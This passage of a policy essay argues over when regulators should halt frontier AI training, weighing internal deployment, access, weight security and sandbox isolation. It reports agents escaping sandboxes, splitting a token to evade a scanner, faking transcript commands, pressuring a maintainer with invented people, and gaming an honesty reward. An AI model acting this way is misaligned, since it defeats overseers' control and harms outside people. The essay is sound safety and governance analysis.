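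Using OpenAI's production set-up in testing would partly defeat the purpose, because a classifier that blocks hacking also hides how well the model can hack. Monitoring is easier to add because it doesn't have to change what the model can try. But in RL, monitoring that blocks an action or ends an attempt may lower the model's reward, and the model could learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the action. When Anthropic adapted the escape detector it had built for tests to its RL environments, it modified the software to avoid rewarding evasion. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought in all tool-using RL and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in July.

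### Tests with a live connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident the same month, though no model escaped. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to test their full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

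In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on July 28, stopped the tests within about an hour, and found no resulting harm. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since such instructions hadn't seemed necessary before. Some runs also contained a faulty task description that made the exercise look unsolvable within the rules. The faulty description can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the description was correct.

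In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulated settings to test whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The replays were themselves simulations, which makes it harder to know what the model would have done otherwise. Even so, the results count against relying on a model's own judgment to limit what it does with a live connection.

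AISI's case shows that a respected tester regarded live internet access as normal. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. The case concerns only testing, so it can't show what a model does in training. It also may not concern access before release, since by the end of August Anthropic had partners using Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

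In Anthropic's four incidents, an outside partner built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions said Claude had no access. The runs that led to the incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. One incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so at least one model with this access was still in development.

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American to lumping these cases together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's tests had a connection that nobody intended, and AISI deliberately supplied one. He thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

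These differences matter for an access score. If a regulator had asked for a list of permitted connections before each test, AISI could have accurately reported live internet access. Anthropic would have wrongly reported none, though a simple network check would have caught the error. OpenAI's list could have been correct but still misleading, as in the earlier example of a sandbox whose package server had an unknown flaw.

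## Use of unreleased models inside the developer

A developer can use a model internally well before anyone outside the company can. Anthropic gave its employees access to Claude Mythos Preview as an agent on February 24, 2026, according to commenters in *joanv's shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model six weeks later, on April 7.

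To use a checkpoint internally, engineers load a copy of its weights onto the company's servers, connect it to agent software, and give it credentials for the systems an employee would use, such as the codebase and the computing cluster. None of this requires more training, and the developer can keep training the original while the copy is in use.

Much of the work is programming. In May, Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code (the changes that end up in the shared codebase) at 80%, a figure cited by Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An agent can also run experiments: it edits the program that trains a small model, starts the training, reads the result and picks the next change. It can write practice problems and worked answers that become another model's training data. Anthropic listed data generation, along with coding, among the heavy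 internal uses of Claude Opus 4.6. And an agent can look after a large training run. OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug training for releases of Codex itself, an example given by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

These jobs blur the line between training and deployment. When an agent launches a small training run, the agent is a deployed model and the model it trains is in development. One model can also be in both stages at once, as Mythos was when Anthropic's employees used it widely during the later stages of its development. Internal models may never reach a final version. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a company can keep fine-tuning an internal system on its own data because the system has no customers who need stability. If those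 data include records of the model's work, using the model also produces data to train it.

A gate on public release, even a permanent ban, does not affect how a developer uses a model internally. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered a "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and was for internal use only. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. This is a problem for a composite trigger, because the capability measurement was becoming less reliable for a model already in use.

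*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that release gates can do harm by widening the gap between what companies have and what the public has seen, which leaves society less time to understand and react to the technology. Release gates may also come too late. The essay uses the fictional scenario AI 2027, in which a model fully automates AI research inside its company and builds a misaligned successor that company and government leaders soon defer to. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it does show that the decisive step could happen without a release.

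### Threats and proposals from 2025

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) made the first extended case for governing internal deployment, which they define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, for economic reasons. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at these companies, so a company that automates their work gains a lead, which it can use to automate more. It may then prefer to keep its best model to itself. Model 2 fits this prediction, though a company can have other reasons for not releasing a model, including safety and cost.

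Their first threat scenario is loss of control. A company unknowingly gives AI research to a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The work gives the system computing power and influence over the next model. If the system has also replaced some of the safety researchers, fewer people could notice what it is doing. Anthropic has since listed similar pathways in its own risk assessment, including ones where a model poisons the training data of future models, plants back doors in code for those models to use, or keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.

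In the second scenario, internal automation speeds up research so much that a company gains enormous economic and political power before outsiders notice, and this disrupts democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. The model might be doing exactly what its owners asked, so a composite trigger that required a bad propensity would miss this case.

Stix and colleagues make five recommendations, which they mean to be layered so that one can catch what another misses:

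- Companies should extend their safety policies to internal use, and test for scheming before it begins.
- They should set rules on who may use a system and for what, with tiers of access and perhaps security clearances.
- A dedicated team and a board should supervise internal deployment and enforce those rules.
- Selected staff and government agencies should get information about a system's capabilities and safeguards before its internal deployment.
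- Companies and governments should prepare joint emergency plans.

They relied most on the precedent of rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, which can restrict handling inside a laboratory before there is any product to sell. They conceded that outsiders knew very little about how AI companies used their own models, so in 2025 they argued more from incentives than from actual incidents. Part of the first recommendation has since become practice. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra's alignment before employees got access to it, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview.

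All five recommendations govern how models are used or prepare for that use going wrong, and none would halt training. In the first scenario, however, the scheming system does its lasting damage through training, by shaping its successor.

### How internal use differs, and what developers could disclose

A model often has fewer safeguards and more access inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper note that companies internally use "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request. Companies may also let a model read private code, change experimental code, start training runs, and call on other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions. In the rough formula from the first section, these conditions can raise both the chance that a model tries something harmful and the chance that the setting fails to stop it.

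Companies have a reason for the lighter safeguards. They know who their employees are and control the environment, so they can accept risks that they wouldn't accept from anonymous customers. This reasoning works well for misuse by strangers, but much less well for a model that takes unwanted actions on its own.

Outsiders also find it harder to hold a developer accountable for internal use. When a public product misbehaves, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can notice, but outsiders learn only what the company chooses to publish about internal use. Anthropic released a risk report on the same day it opened Mythos to internal use. Commenters in the LessWrong thread asked whether the report should have covered Mythos, but they could do so only after Anthropic had published the date.

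Charnock and colleagues try to specify what a developer should publish or tell a regulator. They define an internally deployed model by its tasks instead of its audience. A model counts if it does "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. For deciding on a halt, this seems better than Stix and colleagues' 2025 definition. That definition covers only models exclusive to the developer, so it would leave out a released model that also rewrites training code.

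Several of the proposed disclosures would show how much access and autonomy models have when developers use them internally. Developers would report which tasks the models do, whether they typically work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the frontier training pipeline a human expert reviews. They would also list prohibited uses, which might include a model modifying its own weights, and explain how they had stress-tested their safeguards.

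The stress tests matter because a company could truthfully report that it monitors its internal agents and still have gaps in its safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz's list of problems in the August risk report includes a case where agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted.

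Developers have reasons to withhold details of how they use unreleased models, which could expose research strategy to competitors or show a misaligned model how to evade a monitor. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outsiders. METR's review of Anthropic's research shows how that can work, and also its drawback. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of a marked acceleration in progress to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty, but that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. METR saw that evidence, but other outside readers have to trust its assessment. Periodic reports are also a weak trigger for a halt because a model's access can change between one report and the next.

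### OpenAI suspends internal access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes the clearest case of a developer stopping internal use of a model. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and it had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI gave employees limited, monitored access to it, and it failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't captured.

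Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In an internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of new records, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the original. The leak was fairly harmless, but pausing the model could not have undone it.

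In another case, the model tried to take other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that graded submissions. A scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Checking each command separately could easily miss such a plan.

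OpenAI paused internal deployment. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. The misses included the logins to other machines described earlier and a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it ran. Replays don't reproduce a session exactly, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

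OpenAI describes pausing use of the model but does not mention pausing its training, and part of the repair was more training. A rule requiring a halt to all training of the model after these failures would have blocked that repair, unless it made an exception for safety work. This is good evidence that a developer can suspend use of a model without halting its training, and that sometimes it should.

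The case is also evidence against relying only on tests done before internal use begins. The model had been through the existing tests, and limited use exposed what they had missed. It helped that few people had access, someone was monitoring the model, and OpenAI could withdraw it. Controls on internal use would need to let the developer revoke access after granting it.

But the pause covered only one model in one kind of use, and OpenAI itself judged the repair. Taking the model away from employees did not address the agents that reached the internet during OpenAI's spring RL runs and July tests.

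### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. The rule is an experiment, and the waiting period may grow, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

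The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Amodei regards this as a spectrum, from mundane uses such as writing data-filtering code to models that each build their successor without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do the latter yet but may be able to soon. He argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

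The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require at first, and Anthropic can drop it at any time. It applies to research aimed at better models, so presumably the new model can do other work in the meantime. The wait also starts after training, so it is unclear whether a checkpoint could help with research before training ends, as Mythos might have done under such a rule.

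Older models can keep doing the research during the wait, which reduces its effect. If the new model would make research go at speed v₁ and the old one allows speed v₀, a wait of w days delays the work by roughly:

delay = w × (1 − v₀/v₁)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days. If it makes research only a quarter faster, the delay is just under three days. The wait therefore slows research most when the new model is a big improvement, which is when the extra time is most useful.

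Delays can add up over several generations. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median projections, with very wide ranges, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer slowdown. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

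The same group estimated that Anthropic's separate decision to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks, while research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. This suggests that restricting what a finished model may work on can slow progress more than postponing the next training run, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the postponement happens once and the restriction applies repeatedly.

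### Whether internal use needs its own gate or belongs in a halt

Under Amodei's proposals for legislation, a company would assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model and, separately, each time it deployed one internally. The government could block either. Lifland supports this, though he expects people to contest the judgments because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

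A separate gate seems right for most internal work. If an agent is misusing an employee's credentials, the company can revoke them and stop the agent the same day, which halting its training would not do. OpenAI's repair also shows that training may be part of the solution. A model's internal access is therefore a reason to restrict that access first, and only a weak reason to stop training it.

AI research is harder to separate out. If a regulator halts a large training run but lets the company's agents keep writing training code, generating data, and testing ideas on small models, the company can start again after the halt with a better method and more data, having lost little time. A halt meant to slow the growth of capabilities therefore has to cover this work too, or at least restrict which models may do it. Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks is a reasonable way to define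 the work covered, although it also includes safety research, which a regulator would probably want to continue.

A model's internal access can also justify stopping the training of a different model. Suppose a company finds that an agent has been deceiving its users, and that the agent spent the past month writing data and code for its successor. Revoking the agent's credentials won't fix any problems in that material. It would be sensible to pause the successor's training until people have checked the agent's contributions, even if the successor has no access to anything. The time this takes would depend largely on how much of the agent's work people had already reviewed.

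## Whether stored weights count as access

When a company revokes an agent's credentials and ends its sessions, the model's weights stay on the company's servers. One view is that stored weights don't count as access, because a file can't do anything until someone loads it. Another is that they do, because anyone who copied the file could soon have the model running. One could also see the weights as giving the option to use the model to whoever controls or steals the file, not to the model itself.

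### The case that a stored model has no access

The cold storage example from Sharkey and colleagues fits this view because the saved model has no reachable capabilities. A thief might load the model, but loading it would be the thief's action.

However, developers can't keep weights on a disconnected drive while using them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, lists five settings where weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, service to customers over the internet, and other organisations' machines. In all of these, some computer has the weights loaded or can quickly load them.

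A stored file can also add to the access of another, running system. Suppose an agent has administrator rights on the cluster that stores its own checkpoints. The checkpoints can't do anything on their own, but the agent could load one and start a second copy of itself outside the sessions its developer monitors. For that agent, the file is an affordance, like a password or a payment card. An inspector can check whether an agent has this affordance by looking at its permissions.

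### From a stolen file to a working model

The argument for counting stored weights as access is that a thief who has them needs little else to run the model. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and an estimate of less than $5 per million tokens (about 750,000 words) to run a model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thinks a thief might be able to infer it from them.

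A stolen checkpoint runs without the developer's monitoring, and the thief can train it further, making it more capable than it was when stolen. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that drastically improved a language model's performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the computing used for pretraining.

The cost figures are a few years old, and they are more relevant to a thief who wants to ask the model questions than to one who wants to run many copies of it as a workforce. Running thousands of agents around the clock takes a lot of hardware, which probably limits that use to states, large companies and well-funded criminals. Those groups could start using a stolen file with little further effort. A developer can't recall the file the way it can cancel a stolen password, and may not know that anyone has it.

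This is a good argument for guarding weights closely, but it doesn't show that the model had any access before the theft, only that somebody could quickly give it some.

### The weights as somebody's option

Stored weights are like a financial option, which gives its holder the right to do something later, such as buy a share at a fixed price, with no duty to do it. Whoever holds the weights can run the model tomorrow, connect it to anything, or leave it unused for five years. Identical files can therefore pose different dangers depending on who holds them. If a careful developer has the only copy, it may never be misused, but if the file is on a public website, anyone can decide how to use it.

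This view is the most useful of the three to regulators because it gives them specific things to inspect: who can read the file, how many copies exist, and how hard it would be for someone else to get one. Companies already make a similar distinction. METR's comparison of twelve safety policies lists weight security separately from deployment limits.

The option view works least well for self-exfiltration. If a model copied its own weights to a server it controlled, the model itself would hold the option, and its custody of the weights would be part of its access.

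### How weights leave a developer's custody

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. They include exploiting unpatched software, bribing an employee, finding a less secure copy of the weights, and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

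There is little public evidence that outsiders have stolen a frontier model's weights, though there have been related breaches. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. A company can cut off people who reach a model this way, but it couldn't if they had the weights. The lack of a well-documented theft is only slightly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

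There is better evidence of leaks. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Defences against outsiders don't help much against an insider who already has permission to read the weights.

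Developers also publish weights deliberately. RAND points out that securing particular copies then has no value. ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again* explains that safeguards matter before such a launch because other developers could run the model on their own machines and adapt it. Publication is the easiest route to regulate because it is a form of release, which a deployment gate can cover.

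The evidence for self-exfiltration is indirect. During the July break-in, agents carried out several steps a model would need to remove its own weights. OpenAI reports that one workload encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. An agent also downloaded a private 731-megabyte file. Agents later took over an OpenAI research cluster and obtained tokens there for the service that stores the company's secrets.

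But a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, more than a thousand times the size of that file. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The incident is therefore fairly strong evidence that models can move data past a developer's controls, but almost no evidence that they would try to take their own weights. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. An agent that escapes still has to reach the weights, but it has one fewer barrier to pass.

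A model might be able to run without oversight even if its weights never leave the company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, predicted in late August that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months. Such agents would use the company's own computers, so an alarm on outgoing data might not go off. This is a personal forecast, and Cotra notes that the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. Still, it suggests that a developer should restrict which internal systems can load the weights, as well as outside connections.

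It may also be hard to tell afterwards whether an agent has made a copy. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully faked parts of the transcript by appearing to run one command while running another. The fakes were small. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Cotra says some affected the investigators' own logs.

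### Security levels and where developers stand

RAND's five security levels (SLs) are the most widely used scale for protecting weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | An example of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Monitoring of every copy on the network |
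| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave storage |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

The SL5 example comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and security specialists. The task force plans for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in "enclaves", isolated areas with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. A hypothetical two-terabyte file would take about 33 minutes to leave at one gigabyte per second. At 100 kilobytes per second it would take about 231 days, which gives the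 developer much longer to notice. Because of the limit, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

The draft also separates agents from the weights by running a model's computation inside an enclave and its research experiments outside it. If this worked, it would deny an agent the kind of access to its own checkpoints described earlier. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to exfiltrate itself as an insider threat. Their first version has no specific measures against this, though they expect the defences against state attackers to cover much of it.

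In 2026, developers are some way from this. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which applies a similar scale to research know-how, is loosely consistent with that estimate, since RAND thinks most frontier developers might already follow the practices its lower levels require. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights against states, and that Anthropic didn't seem on track to do so by the time it expected AI to speed up AI progress dramatically.

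"Roughly SL3" is an outside estimate, and a single grade for a whole company can hide weak spots. RAND lists restrictions on shared accounts among its SL1 measures. Yet many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the server that supplied software packages, and in June agents used that credential to get administrator rights on the server. OpenAI didn't keep its weights there, but attackers often use a poorly guarded system to reach a better guarded one.

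### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose the chance of losing control of a set of weights in any one year is h, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year without a loss is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)^t. So:

chance of at least one loss in t years = 1 − (1 − h)^t

The two yearly rates below are made up for illustration. Nobody knows the real ones.

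| Yearly chance of loss | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (weaker security) | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 2% (stronger security) | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |

Stronger security from the start cuts the five-year risk from 41% to about 10%. If the developer takes two years to install it, the five-year risk is about 24%, and 19 percentage points of that come from the first two years. This is a reason to secure existing weights now, even if the best protection won't be ready until 2028 or 2029.

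Extra copies raise the yearly chance of loss. If a developer keeps the weights in three places, each with an independent 4% yearly chance of loss, the combined chance is about 11.5% a year. Moving everything to one of those places would bring it back to 4%. Deleting every copy after two years at the 10% rate would limit the total risk to 19%, but would do nothing about a copy someone had already stolen.

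A constant rate is a simplification, because attackers improve and a more capable model gives them more reason to try. But a theft may matter less as other developers catch up. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have capabilities comparable to its own. If so, a theft would do the most additional damage in the first year or two, which strengthens the case for acting early.

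If a company stops training for a year, the weights it already has still face the same 10% risk of theft that year. But the halt prevents the company from producing more capable weights that could be stolen.

### What OpenAI had to do besides stopping training

OpenAI's response to the July break-in shows how much work this leaves. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents on July 20. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models responsible and locked down the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and inference (running a model to get output) for the main model and models derived from it. It is unclear what was still running between those dates. On July 29 OpenAI found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family.

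OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys so that the old ones would no longer work. Before any of these models can run again, each workload has to meet restrictions on its environment, network access and monitoring.

The checkpoint that turned up on July 29 matters most here, because it took OpenAI nine days to find and shut down every model in the family, even during an emergency and with help from outside experts. An order to stop training would not have covered this checkpoint unless it also applied to inference. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues had recommended that developers track and secure every copy of a highly capable model. A regulator that wanted to halt a model would need an inventory of those copies, and of any derived models, beforehand.

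Quarantine also doesn't remove what a model has left behind. Earlier agents had left a signing key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging credentials in the package server's files. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found these and used them to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had quarantined only the weights of the model that first stole the key, the key would still have worked.

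Deletion would be more final than quarantine and may be better for a model with no further use. But researchers can't test a deleted model to find out why it misbehaved, and outsiders would struggle to verify that no copy survived. Neither step protects the knowledge used to train the model. RAND notes that some research insights can be shared in a brief conversation, so a rival who learned them could use them to train a similar model without stealing any weights.

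### What a halt condition could count

If stored weights counted as access, every model would have access from its first saved checkpoint. A rule that required capability, propensity and access would then depend only on capability and propensity. Under a points rule, every model would get the same points for access, which would have the same effect as lowering the threshold. Either way, access would no longer help to decide which runs to stop.

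That might suit a halt meant to keep dangerous weights from existing, but such a rule would be clearer if it left out access.

Custody of weights varies between developers and can be checked. A rule could require a higher security level for the weights of more capable models, along with a full inventory of copies and a short list of people and systems that can read them. These requirements would work better as a separate security condition than as part of the access score, because the usual remedy for poor custody is tighter security rather than a halt to training. However, if an agent can read or load weights, that ability belongs in the access score with its other permissions, because it is something a running system can do in its present setting.

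Poor security for model weights is a stronger reason to delay a run that hasn't started, because its weights don't exist yet and can't be stolen. Security was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying the pretraining of its next model. Neither a halt nor a security condition can do much about weights that a developer has already published.

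## When cutting access is enough and when training has to stop

If a training run is dangerous because of the model's access, the developer could remove the access and continue training. This is the remedy objection to making access part of a halt condition. On this view, models can have risky access before release, but stopping training is not the right response.

The rough formula from the first section supports cutting access rather than halting training. The expected number of successful attacks is a product, so if a developer can bring the chance that the setting lets an attack through close to zero, the model's capability and behavior hardly matter. Closing a connection may take an afternoon. A halt wastes useful learning, leaves existing checkpoints running with whatever access they have, and may interrupt training that would have made the model behave better. It also gives competitors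 time to catch up. So a regulator who finds a live connection in an RL run should order the developer to close it, after which a halt would serve no purpose.

OpenAI's current practice of training models without internet access mostly follows this reasoning, but it includes a limited halt in case the disconnection fails. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

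### Where disconnecting a model fails

Some training needs live access. A developer can store a copy of the web, but stored pages can't reply to an email or block a visitor who clicks too fast. To teach a model to handle such responses, the developer has to simulate them or give the model live access. If the simulation isn't good enough, cutting access effectively halts that part of the training. The rest can continue because an RL run mixes many environments. The developer can drop the ones that need a live connection, as long as it also removes any tasks elsewhere that have become impossible without access.

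A more serious problem is that isolation may not hold. In October, OpenAI reported using its strongest models to attack its own training environments. The agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one), reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The exercise was meant to find such flaws, and a developer can fix the ones it finds, but OpenAI had been working on containment since July and there were still plenty to find. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the lesson of July was that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

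It is also hard to prove that a sandbox is secure. If testers make n independent attempts to escape and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, if the real run has 10 million sessions and the model seriously tries to escape in one out of 1,000, the expected number of escapes is at most 0.3. If it tries in one session out of ten, the expected number could be as high as 30. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the run, which is optimistic because a model may get better at escaping during RL.

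So whether a sandbox is good enough depends partly on how likely the model is to misbehave, which developers also measure badly. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. A developer that can vouch for neither the sandbox nor the model has a much weaker case for continuing training than one that can vouch for either.

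Cutting access can also come too late to prevent irreversible harm. Developers often discover risky access because a model has used it, so removing it is enough only if the harm from the first incident is tolerable. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That would have been a great improvement in July, but an hour could still be long enough to lose the hypothetical two-terabyte file of weights in the previous section.

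In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess, and it concerns a competitor's incident, but if it is even roughly right, nobody should rely on disconnecting the sandbox afterwards.

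Finally, the run may be teaching the model to behave badly, and disconnecting the model won't fix that. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, losing three days of training, then changed the environments and resumed.

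That repair was easy because Anthropic caught the behavior early, had a clean checkpoint, and knew roughly which environments were responsible. In April it faced a messier problem, because its teams were producing environments faster than it could vet them and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which risks teaching a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Even then, some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A developer in that position doesn't know how far to roll back training, and continuing to train while it finds out may make the model worse.

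### Comparing a gate, isolation and a halt

The expected loss from a model can be divided according to where the harm starts:

expected loss = T + I + W + R

T is the loss from training and testing, I is the loss from internal use, W is the loss from weights that escape the developer's custody, and R is the loss from release. Each loss is the chance of harm multiplied by its size. The best measure is the one with the lowest sum of its own cost and the remaining loss.

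A deployment gate reduces R but has little effect on the rest. The developer loses revenue and the public loses the use of the model. Better isolation mainly reduces T. It may also reduce W slightly, because a model that can't leave its sandbox can't reach the server that stores the weights. It takes engineering work and computing power, and may reduce performance. A halt, usually the most expensive of the three, removes T for as long as it lasts. It doesn't reduce the danger from existing checkpoints, but it prevents any increase that further training would have caused in I, W and R.

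All the figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars and cover six months. In both tables, a gate costs 60, isolation costs 10, and a halt costs 150. A gate removes 90% of R, and isolation removes 10% of W.

The first table is for a moderately capable model that is learning to repair software and has a live connection it doesn't need. Closing the connection makes the sandbox sound, so isolation removes 90% of T. The model is learning nothing alarming, and halting the run would reduce the other three losses by only a fifth.

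| Measure | T | I | W | R | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Gate | 40 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 60 | 122 |
| Isolation | 4 | 10 | 9 | 20 | 10 | 53 |
| Isolation and gate | 4 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 70 | 95 |
| Halt | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 150 | 182 |

Isolation wins easily. A halt would have to cost less than $21 million to beat it.

The second table is for a much more capable model that can sometimes break out, so isolation removes only half of T. The run also strengthens the model's habit of getting around limits, and the model would carry that habit into the company's codebase and later into products. Halting the run would therefore reduce the other three losses by 60%.

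| Measure | T | I | W | R | Cost | Total |
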